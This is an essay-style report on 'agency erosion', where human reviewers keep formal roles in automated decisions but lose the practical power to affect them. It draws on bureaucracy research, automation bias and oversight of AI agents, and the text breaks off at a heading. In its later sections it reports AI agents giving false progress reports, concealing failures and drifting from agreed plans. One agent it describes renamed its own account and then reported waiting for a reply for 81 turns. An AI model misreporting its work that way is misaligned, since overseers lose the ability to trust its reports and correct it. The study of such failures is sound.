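# Agency erosion in automated and procedural systems: present in the process, unable to change it

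## How people come to hold roles in automated and bureaucratic decisions

Agency erosion occurs when a person loses the practical ability to affect a decision process but keeps a formal role in it. The role might be signing a document, approving a step on a screen, keeping watch in a control room or having a right of appeal. It remains in the rules and on the organisation chart, but its holder can no longer in practice understand, refuse, revise or answer for the decision.

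Automation has a broad meaning in this field. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines it as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. The device or system can use AI or an ordinary computer program with fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, also covers both.

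An invented case illustrates these terms. A woman works as a reviewer in a public benefits agency. A fraud-detection system scans the claims the agency is paying and sends those it flags as suspicious to her queue. Each case opens with some information about the claimant, a recommendation, such as stopping the payment, and an approve button. She may decide against the recommendation. She also has a daily target for the number of cases she closes. Formally, the decision is hers, because no payment stops until she acts.

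### Why organisations keep people in the process

An agency that fully trusted its fraud system could let the software stop payments and save the reviewer's salary. The usual reason to keep a reviewer is that any fraud system will flag some honest people, and someone who opens the file may notice that the suspicious deposit was a loan from a sister. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) puts preventing harm first among the goals that policymakers and companies attach to human oversight.

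Some of the evidence on whether people improve decisions in this way is discouraging. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses on decision tasks and gains on creative tasks. It also tended to lead to losses where the AI was already better than the human, and to gains where it was not. Reviewers may still catch some errors, but an agency with a good system cannot assume that they fix more decisions than they spoil.

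People also handle the cases that do not fit. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system, which ought to pass a case to a human when income records contradict the declared income or when no document proves hardship. It warns that many systems have no way to do this and will continue even when their uncertainty is high. Where such a mechanism exists, it can shape the entire human workload. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that software decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international element and the database held too little information. In Dutch income tax, software settled about 90% of 11 million annual returns, and fraud-risk rules selected the others for an official to review.

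The benefits reviewer has this kind of queue. She never sees the claims the system passes as normal, so she has little to compare the suspicious ones with and cannot notice the frauds it misses.

People are also given these roles because the law in many places requires human oversight of important automated decisions, and because others want someone to be answerable. When a claimant loses her income, she wants to know who decided, as does a journalist or a minister. The EDPS cautions that putting a human in the process should not become a way to deflect accountability for what the system does.

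A human role can serve some of these reasons without serving the others. A reviewer's name on a file may be enough to show an auditor that a person took part and to give the minister someone to name as responsible. But it does not help catch errors unless the reviewer has looked at the case and can act on what she finds. An organisation can therefore get much of what it wants from a human role that no longer catches errors, which is one reason such roles last.

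### Approving, monitoring and setting the rules

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. People can oversee a system before an organisation starts using it, while it runs, or afterwards in an audit. The EDPS considers oversight while the system runs the most consequential, because someone can still step in before an output takes effect.

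Within that period people do different jobs under the same name. The benefits reviewer must approve each output before it takes effect, an arrangement engineers and regulators call a human in the loop. A colleague might instead watch a dashboard while the system stops payments on its own, with the power to halt it if the numbers look odd. Wilson and colleagues note that writers on military, aviation and vehicle systems call this "human-on-the-loop", meaning the person can intervene but does not have to.

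A third employee decides which patterns count as suspicious and how high a risk score must be before a claim goes to a reviewer. This employee may never read a claim file, but a small change to the threshold can affect more claimants than the reviewer will meet in a year.

Approving differs from monitoring in its default, meaning what happens if the person does nothing or takes the easiest option. Wilson and colleagues treat this as a design question, asking whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. If the colleague at the dashboard does nothing, the system keeps stopping payments, but if the reviewer does nothing, the claimants in her queue keep their money. However, a reviewer with a daily target cannot do nothing for long, and her easiest option is to press the approve button, so approval is still the default of her job even though the software waits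 for her.

She overrides the system when she departs from its recommendation, for instance by letting a flagged payment continue. Her formal role gives her the authority to do this, but how often she can use it in practice depends largely on the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and sets her working conditions, which here is the agency.

The claimant also has a role, that of the affected person, and it differs from the reviewer's in almost every respect. The decision is about her, she usually learns of it after it has taken effect, and she has to pursue any objection or appeal in her own time. She may not know that software was involved. Wilson and colleagues remark that people rarely describe those affected by a decision as "in the loop". This is strange, since in some systems only the affected person can bring a human into the process, as the history of Dutch student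 grants shows.

### How discretion moved from the counter to the design office

Sociologists were asking how much officials really decide long before computers existed. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of the modern office in *Bureaucracy* (1921). He described an office with fixed duties under general rules, written files, and a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones. The governed can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one, so the system includes roles for both the official who applies a rule and the citizen who may contest the result.

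Weber thought bureaucracy technically superior to every other form of organisation, much as machines are to hand production. Officials follow calculable rules "without regard for persons", which makes them fast, predictable and harder to sway by favour. In most cases, Weber writes in *Economy and Society* (1968 translation), the professional bureaucrat is "a small cog in a ceaselessly moving mechanism" that only those at the very top can start or stop.

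This is an ideal type, a deliberately purified model for comparison with real offices. *Weberian Bureaucracy (2021)*, an encyclopedia article, warns that without this method the model becomes just a list of organisational features. Real officials had more discretion than the cog. Weber himself observed that many angrily rejected the idea of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops out a verdict at the bottom.

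In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with citizens face to face and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued that their decisions, together with the routines and shortcuts they invent to cope with their work, make up the policy the public actually receives.

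In one of his cases, Boston's housing authority tried in 1968 to integrate its projects racially by taking placement decisions away from its staff. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. The plan did not work. Some staff told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files also went missing in the general chaos, so an employee could help an applicant just by finding theirs.

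Lipsky gave three explanations for why discretion survives such attempts. Many situations are too complicated to write down as instructions, and many require officials to respond to the individual person. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and clients' belief that workers can help them, which gives the welfare state some legitimacy. But Lipsky still saw workers as constrained. Caseloads are too large for the individual attention the job requires, so workers process people in bulk, and "rubberstamping" applications is among the habits he describes. Even without computers, a benefits reviewer could end up doing little more than signing files.

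Lipsky also wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines, but one Dutch agency was well on the way to doing so. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed its administration of student grants over several decades. At first officials had enormous latitude and used it badly. They gave women smaller grants on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education.

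The department began to mechanise in the mid-1960s. Computers at first stored records and printed letters, but automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and each time officials had less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person considered the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. By the late 1990s applicants were increasingly entering the data themselves and the clerks' jobs were disappearing too, leaving a system-level bureaucracy in which staff maintain the software and handle no ordinary cases.

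Their other example, traffic fines, shows how little the person at the end of such a process may be able to change. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the system that replaced this, cameras record the offence and a central agency sends the fine with no human involvement. A driver can still appeal to the prosecutor, who is the first official to look at the case. But when Bovens and Zouridis wrote, the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

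Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these agencies moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees, since somebody has to decide what a vague term means before a program can apply it. In the student grant system, the designers chose one reading of the travel expenses rules. An administrative court later rejected it, which suggests that the designers had been making law as much as applying it.

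There are good arguments for automating these decisions. A program is not influenced by things an official might happen to notice, such as who came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research finding that the legal quality of decisions improves when expert systems fully support them. They limit their claim to agencies that process very large numbers of cases under a legal framework, which excludes teaching and nursing. They expect the change to come most easily where the law has an if-then form.

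Later work has qualified the thesis further. Zouridis and colleagues report research on inspectors who kept some of their discretion by behaving strategically, and a study by Jorna and Wagenaar which concluded that front-line discretion had become hidden but had not moved. Officials who enter information into a system can still influence its output. So the front line probably kept more discretion than the 2002 article implied, though officials use it covertly and claimants can hardly rely on it. The people who write the software appear to have gained power. By 2020, Zouridis and colleagues thought that IT engineers had gained discretion since 2000 and that data analysts had joined them.

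### From the cockpit to the AI agent

Engineers came to the same subject through work on machines that could hurt people. The "loop" in "human in the loop" was originally a control circuit, in which a sensor feeds a controller, the controller moves an actuator, and the sensor picks up the result. Wilson and colleagues trace the image to work by Thomas Sheridan and others on supervisory control, in which a person monitors or reprograms such a circuit from a distance. The operator was literally in a loop, sending instructions to the machine and receiving information about their effects.

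Wilson and colleagues object that a decision about a benefit has no such return path. When a reviewer approves stopping a payment to an honest claimant, she does not learn through her job that the claimant was honest. They would like writers to drop the metaphor, and they have a point, but the phrase is so common in regulation and industry that people will probably keep using it.

Research on cockpits and control rooms also established that automation changes the work people do as well as taking over some of their tasks. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) start from this observation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. A pilot who used to fly the plane, for example, now watches instruments. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that this change can leave operators least able to take over when they are most needed.

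The change in the work also affects judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The benefits reviewer shows it if she reads "high risk" and approves without opening the bank statements that would have shown the rating was wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classifications. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among those with more experience.

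The same publication cites the police in Durham, England, as a classic case because officers there frequently followed an algorithm's assessment of who would reoffend. This is weaker evidence than the mammogram study, in which the experimenters knew which suggestions were wrong. The Durham officers may have checked the recommendations they agreed with and found them sound, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether they did.

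AI agents have recently brought this problem to people who never sought a supervisory role. An agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks in many steps and can take actions such as editing files or spending money. Developers commonly design agents to stop and ask the user for permission. According to Mitchell and colleagues, that request combines three traditions. The user has to prevent accidents, as in aviation, and authorise consequential acts, as in the debate over autonomous weapons. The user's responses may also become material for further training, as in machine learning, where people label data and correct outputs.

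The benefits reviewer only has to check, while an agent's user wants the task finished and also has to judge the agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can properly read them. Mitchell and colleagues report that users end up approving one prompt after another and stop paying close attention to what they approve, a decline called approval fatigue.

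## What it means to be present but unable to act

A user with approval fatigue keeps clicking, and the software logs every click as an approval. This is a small and often harmless form of agency erosion. The user's practical ability has shrunk, but the log still records her as taking part in every decision. Practical ability is what a person can actually do, given her knowledge, her time, her options, and how difficult or risky it would be to use them.

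The record belongs in the definition because other people rely on it. If the benefits agency removed its reviewer and let the software stop payments alone, claimants and auditors could find out that no person was checking, and object. When her name is on every file, they will tend to assume that a person checked it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that a recorded human review may be poor evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped a harm. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person appears to supervise the system but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. This is the closest existing concept, although their paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is. Agency erosion also covers people outside the organisation, such as a claimant whose right of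 appeal is useless in practice.

Other writers use similar terms for different things. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories, uses "agency erosion" for what happens when people leave their thinking to a capable system. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes an "erosion of user autonomy" in people whose robots anticipate their needs, and who gradually lose the capacity, opportunity or motivation to act independently. Neither usage requires the person to have a formal role. A man whose care robot does everything before he asks may well be losing autonomy, but nobody keeps a record showing that he approved its actions.

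### Four abilities

The practical ability to affect a decision has several parts, and a person can lose any of them. Understanding is the ability to see enough of a decision's grounds to judge whether it is right. Refusal is the ability to say no, with bearable consequences, and have the refusal take effect. Revision is the ability to change or undo a decision later, or to get someone to change the rule behind it. Accountability is the ability to explain and justify a decision with reasons that were really one's own. For the claimant, accountability means that someone owes her that explanation and that she can find them.

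The division into four is this report's own. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on personal AI assistants, has a longer list: understand, choose, act, refuse, correct and grow. It leaves out accountability, perhaps because someone using a private assistant seldom has to answer to a stranger for the result.

The four abilities can fail separately. For example, a reviewer may understand a case well but have no way to refuse it. However, losing one ability often damages another, since a reviewer who never understood a decision will find it hard to justify.

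### Why presence is not enough

Kasneci and Kasneci observe that many organisations treat the presence of a reviewer as evidence of control. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why it isn't. They were writing mainly about weapons, but their argument applies to a benefits office too. With one step added (the second) to fit a single reviewer, it runs as follows:

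1. A decision is under human control only if it would have come out differently had there been a strong enough human reason for that.
2. For a particular person to be the one in control, the difference has to depend on her. She must be able to notice the reason, and her response must change the result.
3. A formal role does not guarantee that she can do either.
4. So a person can hold the role without controlling the decision.

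Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the requirement in the first premise "tracking". A system can produce good results without responding to the right thing. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes. It was detecting the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

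The reviewer causes the outcome whenever her click stops a payment, but that doesn't seem to be a good reason to reject this premise, because control takes more than causing an outcome. People on potent drugs also cause what they do, and we don't usually think of them as in control of it.

A system can also be under human control when the reviewer has no control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, because the system may respond to the reasons of its designers or of the legislators who set its rules. The designers or legislators then have the control, and the reviewer's presence adds nothing to it. The second premise is only about the reviewer, so this possibility does not refute it.

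One real example is enough to establish the third premise, which is factual. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch among others, describes military officers who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine or understand how the system had classified the person.

This also happens in ordinary use of AI agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in one of the commands that carry it out. If the agent does something irreversible before it asks for approval, the request only notifies the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) adds that a user may make the final decision about whether to use something an AI has made and still not control the action it carries out.

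Some reviewers do catch errors, but anyone who claims that a person is in control of a process has to give a better reason than her presence in it.

### What would be enough

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the most careful account of what else a human overseer needs. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person is in a position to do that only if she meets all four of their conditions.

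| Condition | What it requires | The benefits reviewer lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world | the payment software ignores her overrides |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation in which she is deciding | her screen gives a risk rating and no bank statements |
| Self-control | She can decide on any course of action open to her, and then carry it out | she has not slept for two nights |
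| Fitting intentions | What she intends suits her role | she only wants to reach her daily target |

Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague on purpose. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas software that ranks university applicants may only need to let the reviewer disregard the ranking. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, so calling a person effective means she is effective enough for the setting.

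In discussing causal power, Sterz and colleagues introduce the idea of a pseudo-option, something a person can do that only seems to influence the system. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that by default ignores what the human does. They distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for fun.

Their conditions only partly overlap with the four abilities. Understanding is close to epistemic access. Causal power covers both refusal and revision, which are worth separating because they can fail for different reasons. The reviewer may be too rushed to refuse today, and next month she may be unable to undo an eviction that followed from a stopped payment. Self-control affects everything she does. Fitting intentions have no counterpart, since a reviewer who could do her job properly but doesn't care to has not lost any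 ability.

### Does effectiveness equal responsibility plus good intentions?

Sterz and colleagues don't list accountability as a separate condition for effectiveness because they think their conditions already include it. They define a person as morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. They then add the remaining condition to get the slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions."

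The equation must hold under that definition, but there are at least two reasons to think the definition doesn't capture what people mean by moral responsibility.

Culpable ignorance is one case in which a person can seem responsible for a mistake she was unable to recognise. Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* states the common view that ignorance usually excuses a person unless she is to blame for it. Suppose a reviewer skipped her training last year out of laziness. She now does her best, but she cannot recognise a false alarm and approves one. She seems responsible for the mistake, even though her intentions are now good and her oversight is not effective. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the similar case of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. Philosophers call this "tracing", because they trace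 responsibility back to the earlier choice.

Sterz and colleagues could reply that the reviewer is responsible for skipping the training but not for the later mistake. This would preserve the equation, but only by using a narrower notion of responsibility than most people have. The claimant whose money stopped would presumably blame her for the mistake too.

The other reason comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his thought experiment, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black will intervene, by a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, but only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible even though he had no alternative.

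Suppose the benefits software will stop a payment whichever button the reviewer presses. Unaware of this, she carefully reviews a case of real fraud and approves the stop. She seems to deserve credit for a sound, well-intentioned decision, but if the stop had been a mistake, she could not have prevented it.

This example is less damaging to the equation because Sterz and colleagues are interested in responsibility for reducing a risk. The person in the example plausibly has none for a risk she could not affect, even if she deserves some credit for reading the file. Frankfurt's cases are also disputed. In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, Alvarez argues that they make no sense because they need a mechanism that could cause someone to perform an action he cannot avoid performing, which she thinks is inconsistent with what it is to act.

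The four conditions are useful without the equation, which works for a narrow kind of responsibility but should not be used with the ordinary kind. If an inquiry used it that way after finding a reviewer to blame, it might infer that the oversight was sound, when she may be to blame for being unable to oversee the process.

### Delegation, deskilling and loss of control

People often hand over decisions without losing agency in any worrying sense. A woman whose bank pays her rent automatically does not approve each payment, but she can read her statement, cancel the instruction or change banks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that, on a larger scale, people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Delegation becomes agency erosion if those ways stop working while the formal role remains. This would happen if the bank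 still listed her as the person who authorises each payment but no longer acted on her cancellations.

Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of unaided practice, can cause agency erosion, but either can occur without the other. A navigator who forgets how to use a sextant has lost a skill, but probably not a role that depended on it. A reviewer with thirty years' experience who has only twenty seconds per case suffers agency erosion even though she has kept all her skills.

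In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) survey definitions of "loss of control" and find that most concern humans who can no longer constrain or oversee what an AI does. But agency erosion can occur even when the software does what its owners want. The benefits system may be flagging exactly the claims that management wants it to flag.

Chin and colleagues prefer to define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control is relative to who has it and at what level. In the benefits office, management is in control because it wants to cut payments and is succeeding, while the reviewer has lost control at her level because she wants to protect honest claimants and cannot. In their terms, agency erosion is one kind of loss of control, in which the person still officially has control.

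Being present but unable to act need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents effective human agency at a given time as a number between 0 and 1, and distinguishes a low value from a permanent loss of agency. An office could raise its reviewer's number next week by halving her caseload. However, as the paper acknowledges, a single number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. A society could score well overall while its claimants had almost no influence.

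Situational disempowerment is a different problem, in which a person's interactions with an AI assistant lead her to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that do not fit her values.

### Feeling in control

A person can also feel more or less capable than she is. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Participants recorded three notable experiences in a video diary. The researchers then interviewed each participant for about two hours at home or at work. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, by which Beacock and colleagues mean a general feeling of capability, not moment-to-moment control of the software.

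This feeling persisted even after serious failures. One participant, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot repeatedly reported that it was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. While she waited, she presumably thought the work was getting done, but she had no presentation and was running out of time to make one. She kept using chatbots because she felt they had improved her life overall.

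By contrast, participants in stable circumstances, such as a teacher in Singapore who used AI for administration and lesson planning, tended to find that it helped them do particular tasks better, without feeling that it changed what they could do in general.

Beacock and colleagues relied heavily on what participants told them and did not measure what anyone could do, so even the teacher's gains are self-reported. They also deliberately recruited keen users. Google, which makes one of the chatbots, funded the work and employs several of the researchers. The researchers do acknowledge that some of the perceived gains may be illusory. The interviews illustrate how people can feel more or less able to act than they are, but cannot establish how often this happens.

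*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. These designs reduce overreliance, but people prefer and trust designs that do not reduce it. If an agency let its reviewers vote on which screen design to use, they could easily choose the one that protects claimants least. A reviewer may also wrongly feel like a cog if her overrides all take effect but she never hears what became of them. Surveys of how reviewers feel are therefore a poor way to detect agency erosion.

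### Hard cases

An operator whose stop button isn't connected to the machine has a pseudo-option, with no practical ability to stop the machine. This is true even if the machine never needs stopping or she is confident that she could stop it.

Even a working stop button may not be enough to give an operator control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, a person sees the problem but has no real chance to stop the action before it takes effect. In the other, she tries to stop it but does not regain control. Either way, she lacks the practical ability to stop the action. If the button never worked, the operator had no ability to lose, so nothing has eroded for her. But her role still falls short of what everyone believes it to be, so it makes sense to treat never having the ability like losing it.

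A reviewer who agrees with every output because every output is right is harder to classify, since her file looks identical to that of a colleague who approves everything unread. Under the tracking requirement, the difference depends on whether she would notice a wrong output and whether her refusal would take effect. If both are true, she has lost no agency, and her perfect agreement is what a good reviewer of a good system would produce.

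Judging her by results gives a different answer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Two of them, Baum and Langer, also worked on the four conditions. By that standard her oversight achieves nothing, because there was no harm to prevent. The organization that pays her can reasonably consider this when deciding whether to keep her on, but it doesn't determine whether she has agency.

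Her position may not last, though. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system is reliable, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. The reviewer who would have caught an error in January might miss the same error in December, and nothing in her file would show that she had become less attentive.

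A reviewer might be able to refuse, but only by losing her job. Frankfurt considers the objection that a man facing a terrible penalty can still, strictly speaking, defy the threat and accept the penalty. By that standard, refusal is a real but unattractive option for her, and she has causal power. However, practical ability also depends on the consequences of using an option, so hers is reduced.

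How far a reviewer's power to act has eroded depends on what an ordinary conscientious person in her position could bear. An occasional hero who refuses and loses her job proves that refusal is possible, but not that the organization can rely on the role to stop bad decisions, especially since it must then replace her.

The threat does not automatically excuse her. In another of Frankfurt's cases, a man who has already decided on an action receives a threat that would have forced him to do it anyway. Frankfurt holds him responsible because he did not act because of the threat. Likewise, a reviewer who stops a payment out of dislike for the claimant can't excuse herself by saying her manager would have made her do it, even though she had little practical ability to refuse.

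Finally, a reviewer may freely stop checking. At first this is negligence rather than agency erosion, because she could still check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a person who decides an important matter by tossing a coin and cannot then blame the coin. But if she goes two years without checking while the rules and software change, she may lose the ability to check. That is agency erosion, because she still signs every file, and it is her own fault because responsibility traces back to her earlier choice. The definition of agency erosion should not depend on fault, because a claimant is equally unprotected whether or not the reviewer is to blame.

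In practice, people will often dispute whether someone chose "freely." If the agency expects a reviewer to handle eighty cases a day and a proper check takes twenty minutes, checking every case would take more than 26 hours, so the reviewer has not freely chosen to skip most of the checks.

### If every job limits agency

The obvious objection is that this describes ordinary employment. Nobody in a large organisation understands everything they sign or can undo everything they dislike, and refusing usually has consequences. Weber described the official as a cog in a machine long before such work was automated. If agency erosion only means having limited power, every employee has it and the term is useless.

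Agency erosion requires a gap between what a role supposedly lets its holder do and what the holder can do. Most limits on a job don't create this gap because they are openly known. A supermarket cashier cannot set the price of milk, but no record suggests that she did, and a customer who thinks it too expensive knows to complain to someone else. Her job would have this gap if she had to sign a statement that she had personally judged every price to be fair.

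A person also doesn't need to do everything herself. A pilot depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he cannot repeat before take-off, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as unavoidable. Gaube and colleagues expect several people to share oversight. An operator might check single outputs, while an expert takes the borderline cases and developers monitor the system's behavior over time. A reviewer can have a narrow task as long as she can do it and the problems she passes on reach someone who can act on them.

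The objection is still partly right, because almost every job description exaggerates a little. A manager who "approves all expenditure" does not check the receipts for coffee. It seems sensible to keep the term for gaps that matter to people who rely on the role, as a claimant relies on the reviewer to notice that she is honest. Some cases will still be borderline, as with any concept that comes in degrees.

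It also implies, awkwardly, that an agency could end its reviewer's agency erosion by rewriting her job description. If it announced that the software makes the decisions and she only files them, her role would again match what she can do. Claimants would be no safer, but they would know that nobody was checking the decisions, and they could complain about that.

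## Understanding: when the reviewer cannot see the grounds of a decision

A benefits reviewer can check a decision in two ways. She can examine the system's grounds for it, such as the deposits that raised a claimant's risk score, or she can ignore them and judge from the bank statements whether the claimant is honest. The statements are often enough. If they show that the suspicious money was a loan from a sister, it hardly matters why the software flagged it. But this is slow, because without the system's grounds she doesn't know which of two hundred transactions to look at.

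A decision is opaque to a person who cannot see its grounds. Opacity therefore depends on who is looking; the engineer who wrote the fraud rules can see things that the reviewer cannot. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine-learning models. AI agents have made two other sources important: the volume of material and people's reliance on the system's own account of what it did.

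### Secrecy, missing knowledge and models that resist explanation

Burrell was writing about systems such as credit scoring and fraud detection, whose owners have reasons to keep them secret. A vendor doesn't want competitors to copy its model, and a benefits agency doesn't want fraudsters to learn which deposits attract attention. To judge a flag, the reviewer would need to see the factors behind the score and how much each one counted. Someone has this information and could give it to her. The worry about fraudsters is a weak reason to withhold it from an employee whose job is to catch them, though it does justify keeping it from the public.

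Sometimes information never reaches the person who needs it, even though nobody decided to withhold it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about coding agents, which are AI agents that write and change software. One developer had to ask another team to set up the agent, and could only guess that the other team had chosen the model behind it.

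Disclosure does not help a reviewer who lacks technical knowledge. Another developer in the interviews released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go". Reviewing the code properly meant distinguishing correct code from code that only looked correct, which takes training or a colleague who knows the language. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers tended to trust agents in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to notice a mistake.

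With some models, neither disclosure nor training is enough. A neural network turns its input into an output through a very large number of numerical operations, and an expert who inspects all of them may still find none that corresponds to a reason. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns that a network's diagnosis may rest on an incidental feature, like the snow in photographs of wolves, and that this cannot be verified. The second claim is too strong in general, because researchers can sometimes test for such a feature by altering the input and watching the output, but a physician with one scan and one diagnosis can't do this. If she can't find out whether the network responded to the tumour or to, say, the make of the scanner, all she can do is examine the scan herself.

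### Logs too long to read

An AI agent may give the user a complete log of its work in plain language. The user can still fail to find the grounds of a decision when those grounds take up only three lines out of several thousand.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A person who read the log carefully might have caught many of these mistakes. But the mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared about two-thirds of the run's length after that. A reviewer who started from the faulty result would have had to read back through most of the log to find the cause.

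Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the logs, but still excluded seven that were longer than 200,000 characters, on the grounds that no person or model reads that much in one pass. That many characters of ordinary English is the length of a short novel and would take a person over two hours to read. The model also started with the information that every run had failed, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance whether there is a mistake to find, and most of what she reads will contain nothing wrong.

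She needs a way to find the few lines that matter. Usually this is a summary, and usually the agent writes it.

### Relying on the system's own account

One run that Wang and colleagues describe shows how misleading an agent's reports can be. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Anyone reading these reports would have concluded that Alex was slow to answer, but the log showed that the message had gone to somebody else.

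Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that about 10% of an agent's explanations were wrong, and said the agent sounded very confident anyway. A final answer may not even come from an agent. In a public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had crashed the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs of one system, and the surrounding software had then issued the final answer.

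To check an agent's account, a reviewer needs a record that the agent did not write, such as the messages it actually sent, the files it changed or the payments it made. These records often exist, but there may be thousands of them, so she again has too much to read, and people understandably look for something shorter.

### Treating the plan as the work

Many of the developers in the interviews rarely watched agents work. Instead, they spent time agreeing on a plan with the agent beforehand, and when they reviewed the result, they treated the plan as a shorter but faithful account of what the agent had done. One of them said, "I don't care what it does in between."

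This saves a great deal of effort, but it works well only if agents reliably follow their plans, and the developers themselves gave reasons to doubt that. One said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Another had watched agents make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and make a different one. Developers quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found agents bad at keeping to a direction over time, so they kept the plan visible throughout the work. A plan is good evidence of what someone asked the agent to do, but it doesn't establish what the agent did, just as the benefits agency's policy manual doesn't establish whether an official stopped the right payment.

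These developers also split their work into small tasks, which made the shortcut less risky because the agent had less room to stray from the task. Not all of them used the shortcut. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing how the code worked. Others let the agent run freely, but only on prototypes.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when coding agents were much less capable. The interviews show that some developers take the shortcut, and why. Mitchell and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the interview study, cite it in arguing that people become less able to oversee agents. A single round of interviews can't show such a decline, or how many mistakes the shortcut lets through.

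### Programmers who were confident and wrong

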